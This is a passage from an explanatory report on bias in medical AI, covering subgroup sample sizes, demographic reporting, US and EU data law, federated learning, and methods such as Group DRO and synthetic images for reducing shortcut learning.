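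$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a model that detects 80% of the group's cases in a test.

| Cases in the group | Patients needed | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 400,000 | 76% to 84% |

With 20 cases from the group, the model's true sensitivity there could plausibly be below 60% or above 90%. Even 100 cases may be too few to compare groups. If sensitivity is 70% in this group and 80% for everyone else, a statistical test needs about 137 cases from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At one case per 1,000 patients, that requires data from 137,000 patients.

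Studies of commercial devices are usually far smaller. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Among those that reported a sample size, the median was 300. With the proportions above, a study of 300 patients would include an average of 0.3 ill members of the group. Even if researchers filled half the study with ill patients, only about three of them would belong to the group.

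Researchers can reduce the number of patients they need by choosing hospitals that treat more of the group. Where the group makes up 40% of patients instead of 2%, they need about 5,000 patients to find 100 cases in the group. But if most of the group's cases come from one hospital, researchers may mistake a difference between hospitals for a difference between groups, as could have happened with the pooled X-rays in Lotfinia and colleagues' study.

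### Missing and unreliable demographic records

To find members of a small group, researchers also need a record of who belongs to it. If one in 1,000 patients is a case from the group, but 40% of the group's records lack an ethnicity, researchers need about 167,000 patients to identify 100 cases, rather than 100,000. The cases they find may be unrepresentative. For example, emergency patients will be underrepresented if staff are less likely to ask them about their ethnicity.

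*Gender and racial bias unveiled* found that 84% of the studies it reviewed gave no information about ethnicity and 31% gave none about gender. The US studies did better, but 44% still omitted ethnicity. Studies of eye disease have similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026) examined papers from 2020 to 2023 in highly cited journals and found that 58.6% reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

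Training data tend to be less well documented than clinical tests. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* reviewed 37 clinical studies of AI models for eye care, 28 of which reported patients' gender. The reviewers found information on the training data for 27 of the studies, but only seven of those gave the gender of the people in the data.

A recorded category can also be wrong, and such errors affect small groups most. Suppose a hospital correctly records everyone in a group that makes up 2% of patients, but wrongly assigns 1% of its other patients to the same group. About a third of the people recorded as members would be misclassified. If a model detects 60% of cases in the real group and 90% in everyone else, and the disease is equally common in both, its measured sensitivity for the recorded group would be about 70%. The gap would then appear to be about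 20 percentage points instead of 30.

Alderman and colleagues recommend asking patients to report such attributes themselves wherever possible. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025) proposes that medical AI software carry a label describing how the hospital collected its race and ethnicity data, or stating that the developer does not know. The label would be quick to add, but it would not correct errors in the records.

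### What device makers disclose

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises. Lin, Jain and colleagues found that only 31 of the 691 devices they examined, or 4.5%, had a summary that described participants' demographics. In 13 of those 31, fewer than 20% of participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

Reporting has improved since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The summaries reported participants' sex for 43.5% of the devices and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. An earlier review of devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 had found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6%.

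Describing who took part does not show whether a device works equally well for different groups. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence about fairness, such as separate results for each group, in summaries from 2021 to 2025. They found it in 130 of the 519 summaries they included, and the yearly share rose from 12.8% to 33.5%. But they had excluded another 586 summaries that contained no evidence on any of the six principles they were studying. If those are counted too, the overall share falls from 25% to about 12%.

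A device whose public summary omits demographics may still have been trained on varied data, since companies do not publish everything they know. Even less information is public in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found that companies had disclosed where the training data came from for only five of 14 AI products on sale there. The European Commission is building a public register of medical devices, but it is not yet filled and lacks details of how companies tested their products (*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, 2026).

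### Costs, incentives and trust

Few projects publish what it costs to build a diverse dataset. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five standard templates for describing datasets. Only one has a field for the cost of collecting the data, and they found no dataset that used that template.

The same researchers documented their own dataset, AI-READI, which contains several kinds of data on diabetes, by filling in a template designed for health data. They report that this took more than 15 people and over two months. These figures don't include recruiting patients or harmonising their records.

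The organisations that would have to collect and share clinical data often gain little from it. A hospital that shares records has to pay to prepare them and carries the risk of a leak, while much of the benefit may go to whoever builds the model. Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding rewards for documenting a dataset well.

Companies have reasons to bring devices to market quickly. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI start-ups value FDA authorisation far more than evidence that patients benefit, and that insurers often pay for authorised devices whether or not such evidence exists. Companies also bring most devices to the US market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, which does not require a new trial in a broad population. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure how much each of these pressures matters.

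Testing may be becoming broader. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 FDA summaries and found that the share mentioning testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The model agreed with human reviewers on this point in 86% to 90% of the summaries they checked, so the trend is probably real. But more sites do not necessarily mean more varied patients, and among the devices in Lin, Jain and colleagues' review that reported their number of sites, the median was only four.

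Patients and communities may also have good reasons to refuse to share their data. They bear the risk, but the product may not address their needs. For example, the gold miners described by Terespolsky and colleagues need a silicosis detector, which has little commercial appeal. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that devices authorised in the United States often enter poorer countries without tests on local patients. People there could therefore contribute data and still receive a product that nobody has tested on their population.

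Recording more about people can put them in danger. Alderman and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation, because people identified in the data could be imprisoned or executed for it in some countries. They recommend publishing only group totals when individual records would create such a risk. This protects people but prevents outside researchers from testing how well a model works for the group.

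### The STANDING Together recommendations

Alderman and colleagues' paper sets out the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on diversity in health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors, computer scientists and regulators. In the online votes, dropping a proposal required at least 75% of voters to favour excluding it, and none met that threshold. A meeting of 26 people then removed three proposals and added one, leaving 29 recommendations.

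Eighteen of these recommendations are for people who build datasets. Curators should explain where the data came from, how they selected it and what they told patients about its use. They should list which groups are present, name any that are known to be missing, and give the share of people recorded as "unknown" or "other". They should describe how missing data differs between groups, any changes they made to the records and any likely sources of bias. A dataset from a narrow population can meet these recommendations if its curators document the gaps honestly.

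The other 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to develop or test models. They include identifying the groups that could have worse health outcomes in the setting where the model will be used, and checking how well the model performs for those groups. The recommendations don't list specific groups, because the relevant ones depend on the country and the task.

Support for the recommendations has so far been mostly official recognition. Laws and Cockburn (2025) report in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that the medical device regulators of the United Kingdom and Australia have acknowledged them, as has the UK's Medical Research Council, which funds research. Laws helped write the recommendations, and both Laws and Cockburn acknowledge that applying them in full could be expensive for health systems and that tools to help are lacking. The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator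 or funder requires them.

Heinke and colleagues' results suggest that adoption will be slow. They found 254 datasets that used one of the five templates, but the templates had been used for health data only 18 times. The template designed for health data had been used twice, and it covers 29 of the 51 pieces of information that STANDING Together recommends documenting. Thirteen of the 51, including curators' competing interests and their attempts to reduce bias, appear in none of the five templates. The search ended in September 2024, three months before the final recommendations appeared in a journal, so it shows how rarely curators documented health data this way beforehand, not how many have followed the recommendations since.

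## What do data laws demand and forbid, and does training without pooling data help?

The STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary, but developers must also follow binding laws. Some of these laws require data that represent the people a model will serve, while others restrict collecting and transferring the records needed to build or check such a dataset. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

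| Rule | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU limits on health and ethnicity data (GDPR) | Yes | Apply now, with changes under negotiation |
| EU duty to use representative data (AI Act, Article 10) | Yes, once it applies | From December 2027 for credit and August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU permission to use sensitive data against bias (AI Act, Article 4a) | Yes, as a permission with conditions | Since July 2026 |
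| European Health Data Space | Yes | In force, but applies in stages from March 2027 |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Yes | Apply now |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | No | Main document still a draft in October 2026 |
| US limits on sending bulk health data abroad | Yes | Since April 2025 |
| US limits on asking credit applicants' race | Yes | Apply now, with an exception for mortgages |

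### Europe's duty to use representative data

The EU's AI Act sets data standards for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of where and in what setting people will use the system. Developers must look for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, reduce the ones they find, and identify gaps in the data. A combination of datasets can meet the standard, so no single hospital's data has to be representative on its own.

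Article 10 sets no minimum number of hospitals or patients per group. Data pooled from hospitals with very different disease rates might represent the intended patients well, yet a model trained on it might still learn to predict disease by recognising the hospital. The duty to look for biases could cover that shortcut, but a developer would find it only by running the right test.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices that need outside approval. A system already on sale before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and can limit the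 AI Act's duties there. It could limit the duties in Article 10, so the final requirements for medical devices are still uncertain.

### Health and ethnicity records under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the use of several sensitive kinds of data unless an exception applies. These include health and genetic data, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. A hospital therefore needs both a general legal basis for using patient records and an exception to this ban.

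Exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research under EU or national law. Countries can add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so a consortium may need different approvals in each country. Sending personal data outside the EU requires further safeguards unless the Commission has found the destination's protection adequate. The GDPR does not cover properly anonymised data, but replacing names with codes is usually not enough if someone can still link the codes to patients.

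Article 4a of the AI Act allows limited use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It took effect before the duties in Article 10, so developers can already use it to prepare for them. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final law includes that condition.

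Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. One company could use Article 4a to check whether its model misses more disease in a small ethnic group, but two companies with too few cases each could not use it to merge their ethnicity records. The deletion rule also makes repeat checks harder. Yang and colleagues found that a model's fairness can change at a new hospital, so the developer may need to collect the same kind of data again.

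Changes to the GDPR are under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on 21 October. The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its version would also confirm that developers can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

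Even with a legitimate interest as its general legal basis, a hospital would need an exception to the ban on using health data. The Commission's original proposal included a new exception for AI, but ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it as covering sensitive data that "ends up in" training sets, whereas Article 4a allows deliberate use. The proposed exception would therefore be a poor fit for a dataset made entirely of medical records.

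### Applying for access across Europe

The European Health Data Space may do more to widen access. This regulation will let researchers and companies apply to a national health data access body to use records for approved purposes, including training and testing medical AI. Hospitals and other data holders will have to publish basic descriptions of their datasets, according to a flyer from Portugal's health IT agency (SPMS, 2025). Developers could then search for the kinds of patients missing from their own data before requesting any records.

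Applicants will receive anonymised data if that is enough for their purpose, or coded data if it isn't. They will have to analyse the records in a secure environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out, which could leave gaps if some groups do so more often. The regulation also forbids using the data to deny people credit or insurance.

Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* gives 26 March 2027 as the regulation's general starting date, with later stages in 2029, 2031 and 2035. Most rules on reusing data for research start in 2029, so developers cannot yet rely on the system.

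### Two ways to de-identify records in the United States

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most healthcare providers and insurers, and to companies that handle records for them. It does not restrict the use of data that a hospital has de-identified by either of two methods.

The "safe harbor" route requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs, device serial numbers and most details of dates and addresses. The hospital also must not know of a way to identify patients from what remains. Race and ethnicity are not on the list, so the hospital can keep them. But without serial numbers and exact dates, it can be harder to notice that two scanners of the same model produce different images, or that one scanner replaced another during the year.

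The other route, "expert determination", can preserve more detail. A qualified expert has to conclude that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, and document why. That standard can be hardest to meet for small groups. Suppose an expert wants at least 10 patients to share every combination of age band, sex, region and ethnicity. With five age bands, two sexes and four regions, each ethnic group is split into 40 combinations. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, a group that makes up 80% has an average of 200 patients per combination, but a group that makes up 2% has only five. The hospital might have to merge the smaller group with others, and a developer could then no longer check how well a model works for that group.

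A US Justice Department rule limits exports of bulk sensitive data, even if the data are encrypted or de-identified. Organisations may not sell or license such data to buyers linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, or human genomic data on more than 100. Some other arrangements with these parties, such as hiring them to process data, are legal only with extra security. The rule has exemptions, including for some federally funded research.

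### What the FDA recommends

The FDA gave its advice on data in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the FDA encourages companies to test safety and performance across representative populations and to address bias early. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency still listed finishing the document as a priority in October 2026.

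The FDA's guidance would not be binding even once finalized. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities. A company can depart from the guidance but must still meet the legal requirements for selling its device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on changing a model after authorisation. A company can describe in advance what it intends to change and how it will test the result. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. A company could use such a plan to add data from more hospitals after a device reaches the market.

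### Lenders that may not ask

To prevent discrimination, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids consumer lenders to ask an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. As a result, lenders with detailed financial records often cannot directly measure whether their models make more errors for some racial groups or treat them differently.

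Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders must ask applicants for a loan to buy or refinance their main home about their race, ethnicity and sex, although applicants can decline to answer. Most large mortgage lenders must also report this data to the government, so researchers can compare mortgage decisions by race much more directly than decisions about car loans or credit cards.

For other loans, analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to a group, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If members of the group are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. This method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. It is least reliable for people whose names or neighbourhoods are unusual for their group, so the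 estimated gap between groups can differ from the real one.

In November 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing its test for policies that look neutral but have unequal effects. That test is one of the main reasons for lenders to estimate race. In the EU, Article 10 duties for uses including credit assessment start in December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

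Lenders' data would have a gap even without privacy laws, because lenders learn whether a person repays only if they approve the loan. Suppose 1,000 people with low incomes apply to a lender, and half of them have savings. If all of them received loans, 5% of those with savings and 25% of those without would default. Staff approve only the people with savings, but do not record why. They also approve all 1,000 applicants with high incomes, 8% of whom default.

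The records show a default rate of 5% for low incomes and 8% for high incomes. A model trained on them would treat a low income as a sign of lower risk, although the default rate among all low-income applicants is 15%. The past approval decisions created this shortcut, and more records from the same lender would strengthen it. Other lenders' records would help only if those lenders had approved the kinds of people this one rejected.

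### One round of federated learning

If laws or contracts prevent hospitals from pooling their records, they can train a shared model without moving them. Google researchers introduced the standard method, called federated averaging, in 2016. It works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters, but no patient records.
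4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving larger hospitals more weight, and starts the next round with the result.

If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ patients and its training produces the parameters $w_k$, the new shared model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

In this example, two hospitals train a logistic regression to detect a lung disease, starting with all weights at zero. One feature is a sign in the lungs, coded 1 if it is visible and −1 if not. It matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients at the first hospital and 90% at the second. The other feature is the style of the image, which is always 1 at the first hospital and −1 at the second. The model also has a baseline term, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. The table shows the result of one full training step of size 1 at each hospital.

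| | First hospital | Second hospital | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,000 | 1,000 | |
| Patients with the disease | 75% | 25% | |
| Weight on the lung sign | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Weight on the image style | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Baseline term | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.125 |

The shared weight on the lung sign is three-quarters of 0.30 plus one-quarter of 0.40, which is 0.325. A simple average would be 0.35, so weighting by size moves the result towards the larger hospital's value. A small clinic that supplies 1% of the patients counts for only 1% of the average, even if it is the only site that treats a particular group.

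The shared model has also learned to use the image style, so a patient with the lung sign has a predicted risk of 67% at the first hospital and 55% at the second. Neither hospital could have discovered this shortcut alone, because all its images have the same style. Each raised the weight on the style only to match its own disease rate. When the hospitals' changes are averaged, the changes to the style weight reinforce each other, while the changes to the baseline partly cancel out.

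Pooling the records would have given exactly the same result. If $L_k$ is the average loss at hospital $k$, $L$ the average loss over all the patients and $\eta$ the step size, then

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\big(w - \eta \nabla L_k(w)\big) = w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Hospitals usually train for many steps before averaging their models, to reduce communication. The models can then drift apart in each round, especially if patients differ greatly between hospitals, and the shared model may do worse than one trained on pooled records.

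### Hospitals that trained together

Federated learning has worked in large medical projects. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained a model at 20 institutions around the world to predict patients' oxygen needs from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Its average AUROC across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. When the researchers also tested the single-site models on other sites' patients, the shared model's average advantage was 38%.

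They also tested the model at hospitals that had not taken part in training. At the largest one, it detected 95.0% of the patients who would die or need a ventilator within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88.2% of the others. This is good evidence that the model worked beyond its training sites. But that hospital belonged to the same Massachusetts network as one of the project's leading participants, so its data may have been more like the training data than a randomly chosen hospital's would be. The comparison with the average single-site model also doesn't show whether the shared model would beat the best single-site model. In the earlier studies, models trained on pooled data often failed to do that.

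*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger project, with 71 sites on six continents. Its model outlined glioblastomas, which are rare and aggressive brain tumours, in scans from 6,314 patients. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove, and 23% better for the whole tumour. It also did better on scans from sites left out of training.

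The public model was trained on only 231 patients, so much of the improvement probably came from having far more data. But federated learning made those data available, which is particularly useful for a disease that no single hospital treats often. Recognising the hospital would help the model little, as with the models that trace nerve fibres, so the project is less informative about shortcuts.

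In an earlier study, Sheller and colleagues (2020) trained a federated model on brain scans from 10 institutions. It reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on the same data pooled in one place. This supports federated learning as a substitute for pooling, but it also means that a federated model is likely to share a pooled model's weaknesses.

### What remains difficult

Keeping records at each hospital can make a shortcut harder to find. DeGrave and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing X-rays from different sources and swapping their markers, which is hard to do if nobody can view both sets of images. The hospitals also have to make their units, labels and image formats match, because averaging their models will not resolve the differences.

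Federated learning preserves the record of which source each patient came from. Hospitals could use that record to balance disease rates before training or to apply the methods that look for relationships shared across sources.

Model updates can also reveal private information. In the example above, the first hospital's baseline changed by 0.25 from a starting prediction of 50%, so 75% of its patients had the disease. An update based on one patient can reveal that patient's features. If $x$ holds the features, $y$ is the diagnosis (1 or 0) and $p$ is the predicted risk, a training step changes the weights in proportion to $(y-p)\,x$ and the baseline in proportion to $y-p$. Dividing the first by the second recovers $x$ exactly. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could reconstruct training images from the updates of much more complicated networks,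 although large batches make this harder.

Secure aggregation reduces the risk by encrypting updates so that the coordinator sees only their total. It gives little protection when only two hospitals take part, because either one can subtract its own update from the total, which reveals the other's. Hospitals can also add random noise to their updates, a method called differential privacy. More noise gives stronger protection but usually lowers accuracy, and the loss can be greatest for small groups because the noise more easily hides their few examples.

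Federated learning does not remove the need for a legal basis either, because training uses personal data even if the records never leave the hospital. European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so sharing a model could count as sharing personal data. Hospitals therefore need contracts that settle who may use the model, who is responsible for a leak and who owns the result.

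### Bringing analysts to the data

A secure data environment keeps records on controlled computers, where approved analysts work on them. Staff or software check every result before it leaves. England's OpenSAFELY platform also prevents researchers from seeing real patients' records directly. Researchers write their code using artificial records, and the platform runs it on the real ones.

Analysts can look for shortcuts much as they would in an ordinary dataset if an environment lets them view the records. They could examine a model's mistakes, label chest drains or build a test set with equal disease rates. In a federated project, each hospital would have to do this work separately or give outsiders access to its system.

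Someone still has to bring the hospitals' records together or connect their separate environments. These environments may lack the computing power to train large models, and the checks on results can slow research. To protect patients, many environments block tables with very small counts, which can hide results for the groups with the fewest patients. A trained model is harder to check than a table because it may have memorised details of individual records.

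Hospitals could combine the two approaches by training a shared model with federated learning, then letting approved analysts test it inside each hospital's secure environment. The analysts could compare errors between scanners and patient groups without exporting the records, provided each hospital had recorded those details and had enough patients in each group.

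## What can be done when the missing data cannot be obtained?

Federated learning and secure data environments help only if some hospital has the missing records and lets others use them. Otherwise, a developer can alter existing images, generate new ones or change how the model learns. These methods change which features the model relies on without adding observations of new patients, so the developer usually has to know something about the shortcut in advance.

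### Distorting the images

Data augmentation trains a model on randomly altered copies of each image. If the changes damage a spurious feature but leave the signs of disease visible, the feature becomes less useful as a shortcut.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues tried this on 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in *Drop the shortcuts* (2024). They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. The table compares networks trained on the original and distorted images.

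| Measure | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognising race | 0.94–0.95 | 0.71–0.83 |
| AUROC for recognising sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Average AUROC for ten findings | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| Error-rate gap by race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Error-rate gap by age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Error-rate gap by sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| AUROC gap by age | 0.114 | 0.125 |

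The distortions made race much harder for the network to recognise, but sex hardly any harder. Their effect on fairness was small and mixed. The confidence intervals for the error-rate gaps overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC gaps for age and sex grew slightly. The network could still recognise race more easily than disease.

This method doesn't require a record of anyone's race, age or sex, but the distortion has to suit the shortcut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, showed this by adding artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays. In one version, every training image with a pneumothorax contained faint noise, and in another, each contained a small square in a random place. With standard training, the share of pneumothoraces detected differed by 99 to 100 percentage points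 between test images with and without the shortcut. CutMix, which replaces part of each image with a patch from another, reduced the gap to 13 points for the square but left it at 99 points for the noise, probably because a patch can hide a square but not a pattern that covers the whole image.

### Generating rare combinations

A generator could instead produce the missing images, such as X-rays of a pneumothorax without a chest drain. Most recent studies use diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to a real image, and a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$ by minimising

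$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

where $t$ indicates how much noise there is. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt. A model that has learned about drains and pneumothoraces separately may be able to produce one without the other.

But this objective rewards reproducing the training images, including any spurious links. A generator that perfectly matched the NIH test set would include a drain in 80% of its images for the prompt "pneumothorax", so adding a million of these images would not weaken the link between pneumothorax and drains. Asking for "pneumothorax, no drain" works only if the training images have drain labels. If they include no untreated patients, the generator has no examples of such X-rays to learn from. It might produce a treated patient's X-ray with the drain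 erased, even though that patient's lung may already have partly re-expanded.

Generated images can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 900 healthy and 100 ill patients with dark skin, and the developer adds 800 generated images of ill patients to balance them. Every generated image then shows illness, so any trace left by the generator predicts the disease. Generating images of healthy patients too would weaken the link between the trace and the disease.

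### From better-looking images to better diagnoses

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues used diffusion models to generate extra training examples of underrepresented conditions and groups (*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, 2024). They reported that classifiers for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs became more robust and fairer, including on data from outside the training sources.

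In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified the training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their version samples rare combinations of disease and patient group more often, and learns from doctors' choices between pairs of images. They then trained classifiers on a mix of real and generated images.

On skin images, adding synthetic images from an unmodified generator made the classifier's accuracy vary more between skin tones. A measure of this variation rose from 0.36 with real images alone to 0.41 with images from ordinary Stable Diffusion added, but fell to 0.21 with FairGen. FairGen also gives more weight to poorly served groups when training the classifier, so its images may not account for the whole gain. On chest X-rays, even the unmodified generator improved all four fairness measures.

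The chest X-ray data combined 13,646 images from CheXpert with 576 from a COVID-19 collection. CheXpert's images date from before the pandemic, so every COVID-19 case came from the second collection. A generator trained on these data could learn that collection's image style as part of the disease, as DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers did. Balancing the numbers of men and women would not remove this link between image style and disease.

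It is important to distinguish between three kinds of evidence for generated images:

- **Image quality.** In a blinded review of 20 pairs per image type, experts chose the generated image over a real one as the better match for the disease in 17 pairs of skin images, 11 of X-rays and 5 of brain scans. A convincing image can still contain a shortcut.
- **Performance on familiar sources.** *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports a racial gap in AUROC of 0.014 for one model trained on synthetic X-rays, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones. A small gap at one hospital can grow at another, as Yang and colleagues found.
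- **Performance on real images from new sources.** Li and colleagues tested FairGen on three outside datasets. Accuracy remained competitive, but FairGen did not lead on every fairness measure. The brain-scan test also used a different task, predicting age group instead of dementia.

Models trained on generated images can also do worse on real ones. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) call this the synthetic-to-real gap. Training on synthetic images first and then on real ones can limit the gap. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) compares this approach with training on a mix of both, after filtering out generated X-rays that don't match their prompts.

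### Repainting the background

Developers can keep the disease or object in an image as it is and generate only its surroundings. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) did this with ordinary photographs in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. Their system finds the object, traces its outline and uses a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds. A network then learns to represent the same object similarly against two different backgrounds.

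Training on the generated pictures and matching versions of the same object gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on the waterbird photographs described earlier, compared with 70.8% for standard training. Without the matching step, accuracy fell to 89.6%, so the more varied pictures provided most of the gain but not all of it.

The method requires knowing that the background is spurious and separating it from the object. Such separation is much harder in an X-ray, where a scanner's style affects the same pixels as the disease. Yadav and colleagues tested only ordinary photographs, so their results don't show that the method would help at a new hospital.

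### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Developers can also keep the same images but train on them differently. Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and updates them with

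$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly they change. It then takes a training step to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The table shows one update for patients with a pneumothorax, using $\eta = 1$.

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in standard training | 80% | 20% |
| Average loss | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Group DRO weight before the update | 50% | 50% |
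| Group DRO weight after the update | 27% | 73% |

The next training step therefore gives most of the weight to patients without a drain. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise their weight to 88%. Developers usually choose a much smaller $\eta$. With Yadav and colleagues' value of 0.01, the first update would raise the weight only from 50% to 50.25%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. It can also fail when a large network memorises the few examples in a small group, because their training loss then falls close to zero and giving them more weight has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed strong regularisation or early stopping to prevent this.

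### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except its last layer, then retrains that layer on a small dataset in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, this retrains about 4,000 of roughly 25 million parameters.

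Yadav and colleagues compared this method with others on three sets of photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
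| Repainted backgrounds, then Group DRO | Training and validation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, last-layer retraining did about as well as the far more elaborate method in the last row. The differences of 0.2 and 0.1 points are smaller than the variation between training runs.

Like recalibration, last-layer retraining can only make better use of information that the network already extracts. It should work well if the network has learned the signs of disease but gives them too little weight. It would help little with Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, where the networks barely used the vehicles.

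### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about the disease apart from information about the spurious feature. The network turns each image into two lists of numbers, $z_1$ for predicting the disease and $z_2$ for predicting the spurious feature, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

The first term is the average error of the two predictions. $D$ measures how strongly the lists depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of separating them.

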